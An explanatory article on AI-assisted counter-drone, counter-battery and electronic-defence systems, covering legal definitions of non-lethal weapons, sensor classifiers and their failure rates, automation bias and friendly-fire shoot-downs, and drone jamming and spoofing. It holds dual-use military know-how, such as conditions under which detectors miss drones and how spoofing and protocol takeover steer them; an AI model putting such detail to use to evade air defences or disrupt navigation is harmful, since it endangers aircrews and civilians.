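# AI Systems That Disable Weapons: Counter-Drone, Counter-Battery and Electronic Defence, and Whether They Can Be Non-Lethal

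## What a counter-weapon system is and what "non-lethal" means

A counter-weapon system is a military system meant to target weapons such as drones, missiles, shells or guns. Some of these systems jam an attacking drone's radio link or satellite navigation. Others burn the drone with a laser or hit it with a missile or a smaller drone. Still others trace a shell back to the gun that fired it so that artillery can strike the gun. Navies have used automatic versions since about 1980. Artificial intelligence came later, mainly as software trained on examples to detect and track small objects in camera and radar data, and it spread with the cheap attack drones that Russia and Ukraine now launch in great numbers. Governments describe such systems as defensive and sometimes as non-lethal, but the two words have different meanings, and a system described either way can still hurt people.

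### One drone over Estonia

On 19 May 2026 a fighter aircraft shot down a stray drone over Estonia. People carried out the same steps that an AI-enabled system would partly hand to software.

Latvia warned Estonia about the drone, and Estonian radar confirmed the warning before the drone crossed the border, according to Estonian World's *NATO jet shoots down suspected Ukrainian drone over Estonia*. The drone entered from Russia at noon, heading north-east, and came down at 12:14, according to the Estonian Defence Forces' *Romanian fighter jet downed a UAV in Estonian airspace* (2026). The Aviationist's *Romanian F-16s Shoot Down Rogue Drone in Estonian Airspace* (2026) reports that Romanian F-16s, flying from Lithuania for NATO's Baltic Air Policing mission, were already on a training flight when they were switched to the interception. A Latvian control centre guided them. The Latvian National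 Armed Forces reported that the target was visually identified before the shot, with particular attention to the safety of civilians.

Estonia's defence minister, Hanno Pevkur, said that given the drone's trajectory, "we decided that we need to take it down" (Associated Press, *NATO jet shoots down what's believed to be a Ukrainian drone*, 2026). Agerpres (2026), the Romanian news agency, reported that the aim was to limit the effect on civilians and infrastructure. The jets fired one missile. The wreck fell near Kablaküla, in a marshy area according to Spotmedia's *Romanian F-16 intercepts drone over Estonia, Tallinn thanks Bucharest*, and officials knew of no injuries or civilian damage.

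The drone that a NATO jet shot down in Estonia was probably Ukrainian and heading for a target in Russia. *NATO jet shoots down stray Ukrainian drone in Estonia* (2026), an AFP dispatch published by BSS, reports that a Russian jamming system pushed it off course and that Ukraine apologised. If that account is right, a jammer that blows nothing up sent a strike drone into a country that was not at war, and a second counter-weapon measure, a conventional lethal missile, ended the danger without hurting anyone.

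### Effect, target and purpose

Arguments about these systems often confuse a weapon's effect, target and purpose. Effect means whether the weapon is likely to kill. The target is either a person or an object, which military writers call a materiel target. The purpose is either defence or attack. Knowing one of these does not tell us the other two. For example, a missile that protects a city is defensive but designed to kill, while a jammer that blinds an air-defence radar ahead of a bombing raid injures nobody itself but supports an attack.

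| Means | Effect | Target | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming | Drowns a signal; injures nobody directly, but the weapon may crash or stray | Object: a drone's radio link or navigation receiver | Usually defence; can also cover an attack |
| Laser | Burns or blinds the weapon; the beam can harm eyes, and the wreck falls | Object: a drone, shell or missile | Usually defence |
| Interceptor missile | Destroys by impact or by blast and fragments; can kill people near the explosion or under the debris | Object in flight, usually with nobody aboard | Defence, though some types also shoot down crewed aircraft |
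| Counter-battery fire | Destroys by blast and fragments; often kills the crew | Object on the ground, with people beside it | Defence against the next salvo, by means of an attack |

The target column shows what a system aims at, which is a poor guide to who is close enough to be harmed. Three of the four means strike objects that normally carry no one. Counter-battery fire also aims at objects, but gunners work next to their guns, so an accurate strike on a gun very often hits people too. This matters because the moral case for giving machines more freedom to attack machines than to attack people depends on no one being near the target.

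Destroying a target with nobody aboard can still harm people indirectly. In February 2026 the US military used a laser to destroy a US Customs and Border Protection drone near Fort Hancock, Texas. The agency had not told the military that it was flying there. DroneXL (2026), a trade news site, reported that about two weeks earlier the same laser system had shot down four party balloons near Fort Bliss. That incident closed El Paso's airport for eight hours and sent medical evacuation flights 45 miles away. The errors were in identification and coordination, and the balloon incident put patients at risk.

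### The American definition of a non-lethal weapon

"Non-lethal" has an official meaning in the United States that is narrower than the everyday one. The Department of Defense's *DoD Executive Agent for Non-Lethal Weapons (NLW), and NLW Policy* (2013), or Directive 3000.03E, defines non-lethal weapons as those "explicitly designed and primarily employed to incapacitate targeted personnel or materiel immediately", while minimising deaths, permanent injuries and undesired damage to property or the environment. A non-lethal weapon can therefore target an object, but it must stop that target by "means other than gross physical destruction", rather than by the blast, penetration and fragmentation of ordinary munitions.

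Its effects should also be relatively reversible. The directive's glossary defines reversibility as the ability to return the target to how it worked before the engagement, usually measured by the time and effort recovery takes. In 1996 the Department of Defense used looser wording, accepting either reversible effects or effects that differ between the objects in a weapon's area. Reversibility is an awkward test for anything that flies, because a drone may crash before the jamming stops and its radio receiver recovers.

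Most counter-weapon systems are not non-lethal weapons under this definition. An interceptor that blows a drone apart fails on both means and reversibility, even if it never injures anyone. A laser that burns through an airframe fails on reversibility and probably on means. The directive expressly excludes jamming, which otherwise looks like the best candidate, along with deception and other electronic warfare (the use or denial of the radio spectrum). The Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Policy on Non-Lethal Weapons, and Other New Directives* (2013) noted this exclusion when the directive appeared. The exclusion concerns which policy governs jammers and is not a finding that they are dangerous.

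According to *Non-Lethal Weapons in DoD*, Lieutenant General Anthony Zinni of the US Marine Corps asked for non-lethal weapons in 1995 to protect the last United Nations forces leaving Somalia, and the first directive on them followed in July 1996. The current directive still deals largely with moving or suppressing individuals and stopping vehicles and vessels, rather than disabling weapons.

A weapon that meets the definition of non-lethal may still kill. Directive 3000.03E says such weapons are intended to minimise the probability of death, not to eliminate the risk entirely. A separate Department of Defense instruction on testing human effects rules out any requirement for a zero probability of death or permanent injury. A manual for all the US services, obtained by the Federation of American Scientists, tells commanders to avoid the expectation of a "nonlethal war". Since "non-lethal"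 describes a design aim and a probability, it is useful to ask how likely a given system is to kill someone and who would be at risk.

### Three rules from the law of armed conflict

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law governing the conduct of war, applies to a weapon whether or not it is labelled "non-lethal". Its rules on attacks appear in the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified the Protocol but accepts the core of these rules as binding.

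The principle of distinction requires the parties to a conflict to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Some things, such as a missile or a tank, are military objectives by nature. Others, such as a bridge or a lorry, qualify only through their location, purpose or use. An incoming cruise missile is about as clear a military objective as exists, which is one reason lawyers find anti-missile systems easier to accept than weapons that choose among people. The difficulty is then whether the machine correctly identifies the object as a missile.

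Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. The test depends on what the attacker expected at the time, not on the outcome, and it does not count harm to enemy soldiers. A strike on a gun may therefore lawfully kill its crew, but the attacker must count the expected harm to a family in a farmhouse behind the gun. The same applies to people living beneath a drone that a missile would break up.

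The rule of precautions in attack requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do what is feasible to verify the target, and to choose means and methods that keep civilian harm low. This can affect the choice between a jammer and a missile. US policy holds that having non-lethal weapons available creates no obligation to use them and sets no higher standard for using force. The precautions rule still applies, however, so a commander with two equally effective ways to stop a drone over a town has to consider which one endangers fewer residents.

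Defensive use is not exempt, because the Protocol defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary "whether in offence or in ...". Jamming on its own is usually not violence in this sense, but jamming that foreseeably drops an armed drone onto a street is harder to classify. The Estonian shot fell outside these rules because Estonia was at peace, but the visual identification and the consideration given to people below would also have been expected under IHL.

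### Autonomy and supervision

A weapon system's degree of autonomy does not depend on what it targets. The US Department of Defense's directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), classifies weapons by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". An operator-supervised system is an autonomous weapon that a person watches and can stop before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous system engages only targets that an operator has selected, although it may find, track, identify and rank potential targets, choose when to fire and steer itself to the target.

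Under the directive, whether a system counts as autonomous or semi-autonomous depends on whether an operator has selected its target or target group. An operator who clears a system to hit one particular flight of aircraft has selected a target group, but clearing it to hit any aircraft of a certain model doesn't count, because a type of target is not a specific group. The same system can therefore be semi-autonomous under one order and autonomous under another.

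Ukrainian interceptor drones show why the share of an engagement that is automated is a bad substitute for this test. *One click from operator* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) reports that Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced a combat trial in which an interceptor automated 95 percent of an engagement with a Shahed, the Iranian-designed attack drone that Russia launches in waves. According to DroneXL (2026), an operator still picks the target and authorises the engagement before the software takes over, which makes the interceptor semi-autonomous under the American definitions. In a demonstration of a rival model, SkyFall's P1-SUN, the onboard system marked a decoy with a green square well before a pilot could have spotted it. The pilot told the system to follow the decoy, let go of the controls and pressed a button to strike.

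People outside the field, and some inside it, summarise all this as keeping a human "in the loop". A defence official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* attributed that position to Directive 3000.09. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, pointed out that the directive contains no such requirement. It calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and exempts certain defensive systems from its most senior review. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, treats the lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means as a gap in policy. Delegations discussing a treaty in Geneva use their own definition.

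There is also a dispute about which parts of a weapon system a definition of autonomy should cover. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026), an analysis from a Washington research centre, argues that it should include the software that merges sensor data and assigns targets, as well as the drone or missile. The argument is strong for air defence, where a command network may choose the target and the interceptor only flies to it, so examining the interceptor alone would miss the system's autonomy.

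### From ship guns to cheap drones

Machines have selected and engaged incoming weapons for more than four decades because people can't respond fast enough. A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers three kilometres in ten seconds, which is too little time for a sailor to see it, report it and wait for an order. The US Navy's Phalanx, in service since 1980, is a rapid-fire 20-millimetre gun with its own radar. In automatic mode it searches, tracks and fires by itself, but the crew can stop it, so it would now be called an operator-supervised system.

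The US Army brought a land version to Iraq in the mid-2000s to shoot down rockets and mortar bombs aimed at bases. It fired shells that destroy themselves in the air, because rounds that miss over a city would otherwise land in it. Israel's Iron Dome, operational since 2011, added a prediction of where each rocket will land. It lets those bound for open ground fall, which saves interceptors and avoids needless explosions overhead.

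These systems faced targets that were fast and hard to mistake for anything harmless. The Shahed, by contrast, is slow compared with a missile, and Russia launches it in large numbers. CSIS counts about 5,300 Shahed-type drones in Russia's attacks of October 2025, compared with 222 cruise and ballistic missiles. Defenders run out of expensive interceptors against such numbers. When the Shahed first appeared over Ukraine in autumn 2022, the country had few ways to stop it, according to The Pioneer's *How Ukraine's front line became a laboratory for drone innovation*. Euromaidan Press reports that Ukraine began sending up small drones of its own to stop Shaheds in mid-2024 and produced them at scale from early 2025. The cheapest cost less than 1,500 dollars, according to The Star's *Inside Ukraine's drive to defeat the dreaded Shahed drone* (2026).

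Interception is still difficult, even with cheap interceptors. A crew has only a few minutes from when a Shahed appears on radar until it flies out of range, and in that time the pilot must steer the interceptor close enough to see the Shahed through a camera. One soldier told The Star about a night when ten launches failed to find a single Shahed. Results in the United States are also modest. Military Times (2026) reported that General Gregory Guillot, who heads the US command for North America, told senators that the military now defeats about a quarter of the drones it detects over its installations, up from almost none a year before.

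SkyFall says it can produce 50,000 interceptors a month, but DroneXL names the supply of skilled pilots as the bottleneck. SkyFall is testing a system that launches automatically when radar detects an attack, so that one person could oversee several engagements at once. The operator would still choose the target and approve the strike, but no official has explained on the record what will happen to those steps when hundreds of Shaheds arrive in one night, faster than anyone can approve strikes one by one.

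## How a machine decides that an object is a weapon

Before a counter-weapon system jams or shoots at an object, it has to estimate what the object is from the signals it receives. Sensors detect an echo, a radio transmission, a sound or a patch of pixels. Software joins these detections into a track, an estimate of where one object is and where it is heading. A classifier, a model trained on labelled examples, attaches a label such as "bird" or "drone". A further calculation estimates how dangerous the object is, and a rule that people wrote beforehand determines whether the system may fire or must ask an operator. Errors at one step carry into the next, so if the classifier labels a gull as a drone, the engagement rule treats it as one.

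### What each sensor picks up

Radar sends out radio pulses and times the echoes to find an object's distance. The change in the echo's frequency, called the Doppler shift, gives the object's speed towards or away from the antenna. Radar works in darkness and does not need the target to transmit anything. But small drones reflect little energy and often move slowly relative to the clutter around them, according to *A Variational Message Passing Framework for Multi-Sensor Multi-Object Tracking* (2026). Clutter is unwanted echoes from trees, buildings and the ground, and a filter that removes it can also remove a hovering drone. The US Federal Aviation Administration warned in a letter that some detection systems lost a drone when it stopped moving, Insurance Journal (2018) reported.

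On radar, small drones are most often confused with birds because their echoes are about equally strong. A drone's spinning propellers add rapid variations to the echo's frequency, called a micro-Doppler signature. *Multi-Target Micro-Motion Parameter Estimation using MIMO-FMCW Radar with Limited Measurements* (2026) lists this signature among the features that help distinguish drones from birds.

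Radio-frequency sensors detect the link between a drone and its pilot and compare it with known signals. They work best on popular models. Gould, an American airport-security official, told the trade publication Defense Daily that equipment is not necessarily tuned to drones from makers other than DJI, the Chinese company whose signals are predictable. Heavy radio traffic also interferes with the sensors, and according to the FAA's letter, it sometimes made detection impossible near airports. *Classification and detection of multiple UAVs using rational Gaussian wavelet neural networks* (2026) notes that these sensors have nothing to identify when a drone flies itself or its pilot steers it through an optical fibre.

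Microphones can pick up those drones. In *Acoustic UAV Detection in Battlefield Scenarios*, Vilhurin, Sydorskyi and Shevtsov (2026) trained neural networks on nine-second clips from field tests in Ukraine, away from the fighting. They tuned the system on winter recordings and tested it on spring recordings made only in combat zones. Their best system found 97 percent of the small-drone clips in the winter set but 74 percent in the spring set, where 93 percent of its alarms were correct. An older model from Zvook, the Ukrainian company that supplied the data, fell from 94 to 60 percent. By the researchers' measurements, the drones sounded much the same in both seasons, but the background noise had changed.

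Cameras give an operator an image to look at, and thermal cameras do so at night. Lenhard, Kels and Koch (2026), in *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?*, tested seven versions of a widely used image detector on about 70,000 thermal frames. Only 3 percent of one version's detections were wrong, but it missed 54 percent of the drones. The version that missed the fewest still missed 42 percent, and 37 percent of its detections were wrong. Most of the difference between versions comes from how readily each one reports a drone, a setting the designer has to choose.

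The 3 percent version missed 12 percent of drones over water, 22 percent against the sky and 68 percent in urban scenes. It missed 65 percent of drones whose temperature was close to that of their surroundings, and it repeatedly labelled aircraft as drones. These figures are for single frames, and a camera that takes 25 frames a second gets many chances to detect a drone. But extra frames help little when the misses share a cause, so a drone flying in front of a warm wall may go undetected until it has passed the wall.

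### Why test scores shrink outdoors

Many published scores are far higher than these, partly because of how researchers test. Collections of drone radio signals usually hold a few long recordings, which researchers cut into many short segments. If they shuffle the segments before splitting them into training and test sets, pieces of one flight land in both, and a classifier can score well by recognising that flight's background noise.

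Shulman (2026) shows in *How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate?* that when there are few recordings and many measured features, some combination of irrelevant features will almost always sort the recordings correctly by luck. Cover's theorem, which describes when a flat boundary can separate labelled points, makes this nearly certain as long as there are no more recordings than features. In Shulman's simulation, the best achievable accuracy on new flights was about 65 percent, but the shuffled test gave close to 100 percent. When Shulman held back whole recordings for the test, the same classifier scored about 50 percent, no better than chance.

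The same happened with real signals. Shulman's classifier was meant to tell two commercial drone models apart, but its score on a scale from 0 to 1 fell from 0.74 to 0.46, again the level of chance. Detecting that some drone was present held up better, with about 72 percent of drone segments detected at a 1 percent false-alarm rate. The detection rate varied widely between flights, and the dataset contains only one recording without a drone, so 72 percent may be too high.

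*DroneShield-AI* (2026) reports much better results on the same dataset, with 13 misses in 1,776 drone segments and 14 false alarms in 384 segments without a drone, but the single background recording weakens this result too. In its sound detection test, a neural network scored 98 percent, but four simple statistics scored 93 percent on the same clips because the drone and no-drone sounds came from unrelated collections. *EchoHawk* (2026) recommends keeping each recording session entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set.

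Camera-based detection also transfers poorly to new data. One of the models that Lenhard and colleagues trained missed 54 percent of drones in its own collection and 99.9 percent in another, whose thermal images used false colours instead of shades of grey. Official trials have added little evidence so far. In FAA tests at five American airports, 62 percent of the detection technologies and 33 percent of the technologies for stopping drones completed the programme, according to Defense Daily's *FAA Drone Detection And Mitigation Testing Shows Mixed Results*, but the agency was still analysing how well they had worked. The Ukrainian sound test is therefore the best guide to field performance here, since it used new places, a new season and real fighting. A strong system lost about a quarter of its detections in that test.

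### From detections to an engagement

Tracking removes many errors that a single sensor makes. A noise spike in a radar receiver seldom reappears a moment later at a place a flying object could have reached, so software can discard most spikes by waiting for several consistent detections, though this takes time. The hard part is deciding which detections belong to which object. *Joint Data Association and Tracking for Surveillance Radar Using Gaussian Processes* (Westerkam and Pedersen, 2026) presents a method that estimates an object's path and which detections belong to it at the same time. The method outperformed two established trackers over a wide range of detection probabilities, though only for one target at a time.

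Sensor fusion combines data from different sensors into a single track. A radar may supply an object's distance and a microphone the sound of its propeller. In outdoor trials, the combination outperformed either sensor alone, according to *Radar and Acoustic Sensor Fusion using a Transformer Encoder* (2025). Measuring this gain requires data from sensors that recorded the same flights at the same time. *DroneShield-AI* includes working fusion software but no accuracy figure for it, because its radio, sound and image data came from three unrelated collections.

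The classifier then labels the track. A standard classifier divides its confidence among the labels in its training data, so it still assigns one of them to a type of drone that was not in that data. Designers can add an "unknown" label, which leaves the decision to the operator. Even a correct label may not settle whether to shoot the object down. Russia launches cheap decoys among its Shaheds, and these are drones, but they are not worth an expensive missile. Both armies in Ukraine fly the same Chinese quadcopters, and the sound of a propeller does not reveal who owns the drone. The object that a US laser destroyed in Texas was a drone, as expected, but it belonged to a border agency.

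Estimating the threat therefore requires information beyond the object's type. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares the US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis air-defence systems. Both can assign an identity to a track based on its location, speed and reply to identification friend or foe (IFF), a coded radio query that friendly aircraft should answer. A missing reply is weak evidence of hostility because the transponder may be broken or switched off. A 1991 Navy training manual stated that the IFF equipment might be faulty, but that crews who were short of time and had no correct reply "must assume that the contact is an enemy".

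The last step is to apply the engagement rule. In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, the system ranks the threats and an operator orders each shot. In automatic mode, it fires at anything that meets set conditions unless the operator stops it, which makes it operator-supervised under the Pentagon's definition. Aegis has equivalent modes.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a detector follows 10,000 tracks a day, mostly birds, balloons and ordinary aircraft, and 10 of them are hostile. It catches 99 percent of the hostile tracks and wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless ones. On an average day it raises about 10 true alarms and 100 false ones (1 percent of 9,990), so only about 9 percent of its alarms are real. This happens because harmless tracks outnumber hostile ones by about a thousand to one. In its 2018 letter, the FAA said that airports needed large numbers of people to monitor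 the systems because there were so many false alarms.

The table changes one assumption at a time. In the fifth row, the zone is closed to other traffic, so only 100 harmless tracks remain in it.

| Arrangement | Hostile tracks caught, of 10 | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor, 99% detection, 1% false alarms | 9.9 | 100 | 9% |
| Two such sensors must agree, errors independent | 9.8 | 1 | 91% |
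| Two must agree, but the second repeats a tenth of the first's false alarms | 9.8 | 10 | 50% |
| Two independent sensors must agree, each with 72% detection and 1% false alarms | 5.2 | 1 | 84% |
| One sensor, 99% detection, restricted zone | 9.9 | 1 | 91% |

A second sensor helps greatly if its errors are independent of the first one's, but this is hard to achieve because a large bird may fool both a radar and a distant camera. Requiring both sensors to agree also lets more hostile drones through. If each sensor independently detected 72 percent of them, the rate Shulman measured, the pair would miss almost half.

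Restricting airspace makes a detector's alarms more likely to be correct, even with no change to the detector, because fewer harmless aircraft fly there. Ukraine closed its skies to civil flights in February 2022, so a slow, low track at night over Ukraine is very likely to be a Shahed, while the same track near El Paso may be a party balloon. But the restriction also increases the risk to any harmless aircraft that strays into the zone, because operators there learn that nearly every alarm is real and have good reason to believe the machine.

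### Seconds to decide

A Shahed flies at roughly 185 kilometres an hour, so one spotted 10 kilometres away arrives in a little over three minutes. That gives one person time to check the camera, ask whether a friendly drone is in the area and approve a shot. If twenty arrive together, the same person has about ten seconds for each. Even a single ballistic missile leaves very little time, which is why automatic engagement was Patriot's default mode, according to US Army guidance from 2002.

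Saturation attacks also push operators toward automatic mode, which may make fewer mistakes per shot for a while because most objects in the sky during a raid are hostile. The risk grows at the edges of the raid, when friendly fighters return through the defended airspace and the system's conditions for firing have not changed.

Keeping the operator in charge of each shot does not remove the problem, because people tend to rely too heavily on automated output. This tendency, called automation bias, can lead them to act on a wrong alert or to do nothing because no alert came. *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the research on AI risks, describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did a labelling task with AI help. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra effort or when they had a favourable attitude to AI.

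*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) used a test closer to air defence. In it, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point had 10 or 7 seconds to decide from wing and tail shapes whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, sometimes wrong, from what the survey described as an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The study compared them with 702 members of the public in nine countries, of similar age and education, who had taken the same test in 2022. The public followed wrong advice from the algorithm in 9 percent of the trials in which they could have checked the answer themselves. Cadets changed their answers little more than half as often as the public. They did so 8.5 percent of the time when the survey described the adviser as thoroughly tested and 4.6 percent when it described the adviser as less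 tested, while the public reacted almost identically to both.

Training may explain the difference, as the three researchers suggest, but a simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at the task and so had less reason to defer to anyone. In the practice rounds they identified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52 percent, about what guessing would give. The cadets also treated human and algorithmic advice almost alike, which points to a general willingness to take advice more than to a special faith in machines. The study was a survey, so none of them had a radar screen, a missile to fire or a night of real alarms to handle.

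Experience does not reliably protect people from automation bias. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites evidence that less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow an AI system's recommendation. It also cites an older study in which experienced pilots were more likely than novices to miss what the automation had failed to flag.

### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot system classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmitters, and therefore as a threat to the battery. The aircraft's identification friend or foe (IFF) system did not respond to the battery's query. The battery's crew fired, killing both airmen. On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing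 its pilot, after the system classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile.

In its review, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, blamed a series of failures by both people and machines, including the system's operating philosophy, displays and software. Patriot had about nine Iraqi missiles to target during the war, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. The board noted that with so many friendly aircraft in view of so many radars, even a very rare error was likely to kill someone. This is the base-rate problem from the worked example, with a far smaller share of hostile objects.

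In some of the incidents, according to the brief by Kahn and colleagues, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and an operator confirmed the shot at a wrongly identified track. They attribute this to Army practice. Guidance favoured automatic mode, training consisted of rote drills, and the system had a good reputation from the 1991 Gulf War, so crews learned to react quickly and trust it.

The Navy trained its Aegis crews to rely on their own judgement, and that failed too. In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 while fighting Iranian boats, killing all 290 people aboard. Aegis had correctly shown a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one. Better identification by the machine would not have saved the airliner, because the crew already had the correct information and, under great stress, did not take it in.

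### Azerbaijan Airlines Flight 8243

On 25 December 2024 an Azerbaijan Airlines Embraer 190 left Baku for Grozny, in southern Russia, while Russian air defences there were firing at Ukrainian drones. Something damaged the aircraft as it tried to land. The crew lost most of the control over it, crossed the Caspian Sea and crashed near Aktau in Kazakhstan. Of the 67 people on board, 38 died, according to *Russia and Azerbaijan Have Settled All Issues over the AZAL Air Crash* (Mironov, 2026), an article on the Russian state news site Vesti.

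Russia's aviation authority first suggested that the aircraft had hit birds. Three days after the crash, President Vladimir Putin apologised to Azerbaijan's president, Ilham Aliyev, that the incident had happened in Russian airspace. He said that air defences had been active, but did not say that they had hit the airliner. The next day Aliyev said that fire from the ground had damaged the aircraft, that electronic warfare had also affected it, and that Russia had tried to hide the cause. Kazakhstan's preliminary report of February 2025 described holes in the fuselage from outside objects. When the two presidents met in Dushanbe in October 2025, Putin said that two Russian missiles had exploded about ten metres from the aircraft while the defenders were tracking Ukrainian drones, and that the air-defence system had suffered technical failures.

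Russia and Azerbaijan reached a settlement in April 2026 that included compensation (Petrova, *Russia and Azerbaijan Agree on Compensation for the AZAL Plane Crash*, 2026). In July, Azerbaijan's foreign minister said direct flights would soon resume (The Moscow Times, *Azerbaijan and Russia to Restore Direct Flights Halted After Deadly Plane Crash*, 2026).

Putin's account leaves open whether the defenders mistook the airliner for a drone or fired at a real drone without making sure that nothing else was close by. A perfect classifier would have prevented only the first error. In either case, an airliner on a scheduled flight was in the same airspace as the drones. Closing Grozny to civil traffic when the drones approached would have protected its passengers from both errors, whatever the quality of the sensors.

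### Friendly fire in the 2026 war with Iran

Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters on the morning of 2 March 2026, local time, according to US Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait* (2026). The aircraft were supporting the American campaign against Iran, and Kuwait was under attack from Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected and survived, and Kuwait acknowledged the mistake. Central Command did not give a cause in the announcement, so the incident is evidence that a crowded sky is dangerous for friendly aircraft, but it is not yet evidence for or against automation.

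On 4 December 2026 an American F-16 pilot ejected over the Strait of Hormuz because of what Central Command called "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'*). No ground battery was involved, but this incident too followed a series of Iranian drone and missile attacks. Slayton also recalls the F/A-18 that the US Navy shot down over the Red Sea in December 2024 while it was trying to intercept missiles from the Houthis, the Iranian-backed movement in Yemen. The defenders in Kuwait and the Red Sea belonged to different countries, but both were watching for missiles when a friendly fighter flew into view.

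## Jamming and false signals

Once a system has classified an object as a hostile drone, the cheapest response is often to interfere with its radio signals, which uses no explosives or ammunition. But the interference also reaches other receivers, and the defender usually cannot choose where the drone comes down.

### The signals a drone depends on

Most small drones use three kinds of radio signal. The control link carries the pilot's commands to the drone, and the video link carries the camera's picture back to the pilot. The third kind comes from navigation satellites, such as the American GPS, and the drone uses it to calculate its position. A pilot who steers by camera can manage without satellites. A basic Shahed flies to fixed coordinates without a pilot, so it needs the satellites but neither link.

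Jamming transmits noise on a signal's frequency until the receiver can no longer pick out the signal. Spoofing transmits a counterfeit signal that the receiver accepts as real. A satellite-navigation spoofer imitates all the satellites at once from a single antenna, as the engineer Todd Humphreys explains in Scientific American's *Why ships in the Strait of Hormuz can't trust their navigation screens*. Protocol takeover imitates the pilot's controller so that the drone obeys the defender. Takeover works best on popular commercial models, whose message formats engineers have had time to study, and strong encryption can prevent it.

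| Method | What the drone usually does | What determines where it comes down |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming the control link | Hovers, lands, flies home or falls | Its programmed response, its battery and the wind |
| Jamming the video link | Keeps flying while the pilot sees nothing | The pilot's guesswork |
| Jamming satellite navigation | Drifts, or continues on its other sensors | The errors of those sensors |
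| Spoofing satellite navigation | Steers by a false position | The defender, roughly |
| Protocol takeover | Follows the defender's commands | The defender |

When a typical commercial drone loses its position, it hovers, tries to return home or makes an emergency landing, according to *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026). Returning home is the safest of these responses, but it requires a position, so satellite jamming can prevent it. Some drones can switch from GPS to Europe's Galileo or Russia's GLONASS, because jamming every satellite system at once is harder. *Electronic Warfare Cyberattacks, Countermeasures and Modern Defensive Strategies of UAV Avionics* (2025), which describes this option, also lists self-destruction as a programmed response to losing the ground station, to keep the drone out of enemy hands. Jamming a drone programmed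 this way could set off its explosives above a street.

Long-range drones usually also carry inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation so that software can estimate the route flown. A constant acceleration error of 0.01 metres per second squared, about a thousandth of gravity, puts the estimated position off by half the error times the square of the time, or 18 metres after one minute and 1.8 kilometres after ten. A Shahed flies about 3 kilometres in one minute and 31 in ten. Under this assumption, jamming satellite signals only around a power station would barely protect it, while jamming them across the surrounding district could send the drone well off target. The wider jamming also affects many more people.

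### What machine learning adds

A basic jammer blankets every frequency a drone might use, which takes a lot of power and disrupts other users. Machine learning can make jamming more selective. A classifier takes a short recording of the radio spectrum and labels the signals in it, such as a particular manufacturer's drone control link, a Wi-Fi router or a mobile phone. Software then chooses a response, such as jamming only the frequencies the drone is using, or attempting a takeover if the drone's protocol is known.

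Choosing a jamming method is difficult because the jammer cannot directly observe what the drone's receiver picks up. The software has to infer success from the drone's behaviour, such as slowing, circling or changing frequency. Researchers often treat this as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which an algorithm mostly repeats the option with the best record so far but occasionally tries another in case it works better. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began a programme in 2010 to build jammers that learn in the field how to disrupt unfamiliar radio links. However, a drone that arrives in twenty seconds leaves time for few trials.

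Identifying a drone by its signal is also unreliable. Shulman's classifier could not tell two commercial drone models apart on new flights. A jammer that relies on such a classifier may choose a response meant for a different drone, and if it jams every frequency when unsure, bystanders gain nothing from the classifier. Armies seldom publish how well their adaptive jammers work, so the promised benefit to bystanders is hard to check.

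A jammer that does all this without an operator selects and engages targets by itself, although US policy exempts some non-kinetic systems aimed at objects from its most senior review.

### Why the effect spreads so far

Radio power spreads over an ever larger sphere as it travels, so the power a receiver gets falls with the square of the distance. A receiver twice as far away gets a quarter of the power. Navigation satellites are about 20,000 kilometres up, so their signals are extremely weak when they reach the ground. For the main civilian GPS signal, the specified minimum power received by a simple antenna on the ground is only about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁶ watts.

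For a transmitter with nothing between it and the receiver, the textbook formula is:

received power = transmitted power × (wavelength ÷ (4π × distance))²

The GPS signal's wavelength is 0.19 metres. A one-watt transmitter at that wavelength delivers about 2.3 × 10⁻¹² watts to a receiver 10 kilometres away, roughly 16,000 times as much as the satellite does. A GPS receiver can pick out a signal much weaker than the noise around it because it knows the signal's pattern in advance, but ordinary receivers cannot overcome a difference this large. At 100 kilometres the same transmitter still delivers about 160 times as much power as the satellite, and military jammers transmit far more than one watt.

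Hills, buildings and the curve of the Earth block much of a jammer's signal before it reaches receivers on the ground. But an airliner flying at 10 kilometres is in direct view of transmitters up to about 350 kilometres away. A jammer may therefore miss a drone flying low behind a ridge and still affect a passenger jet in the next country.

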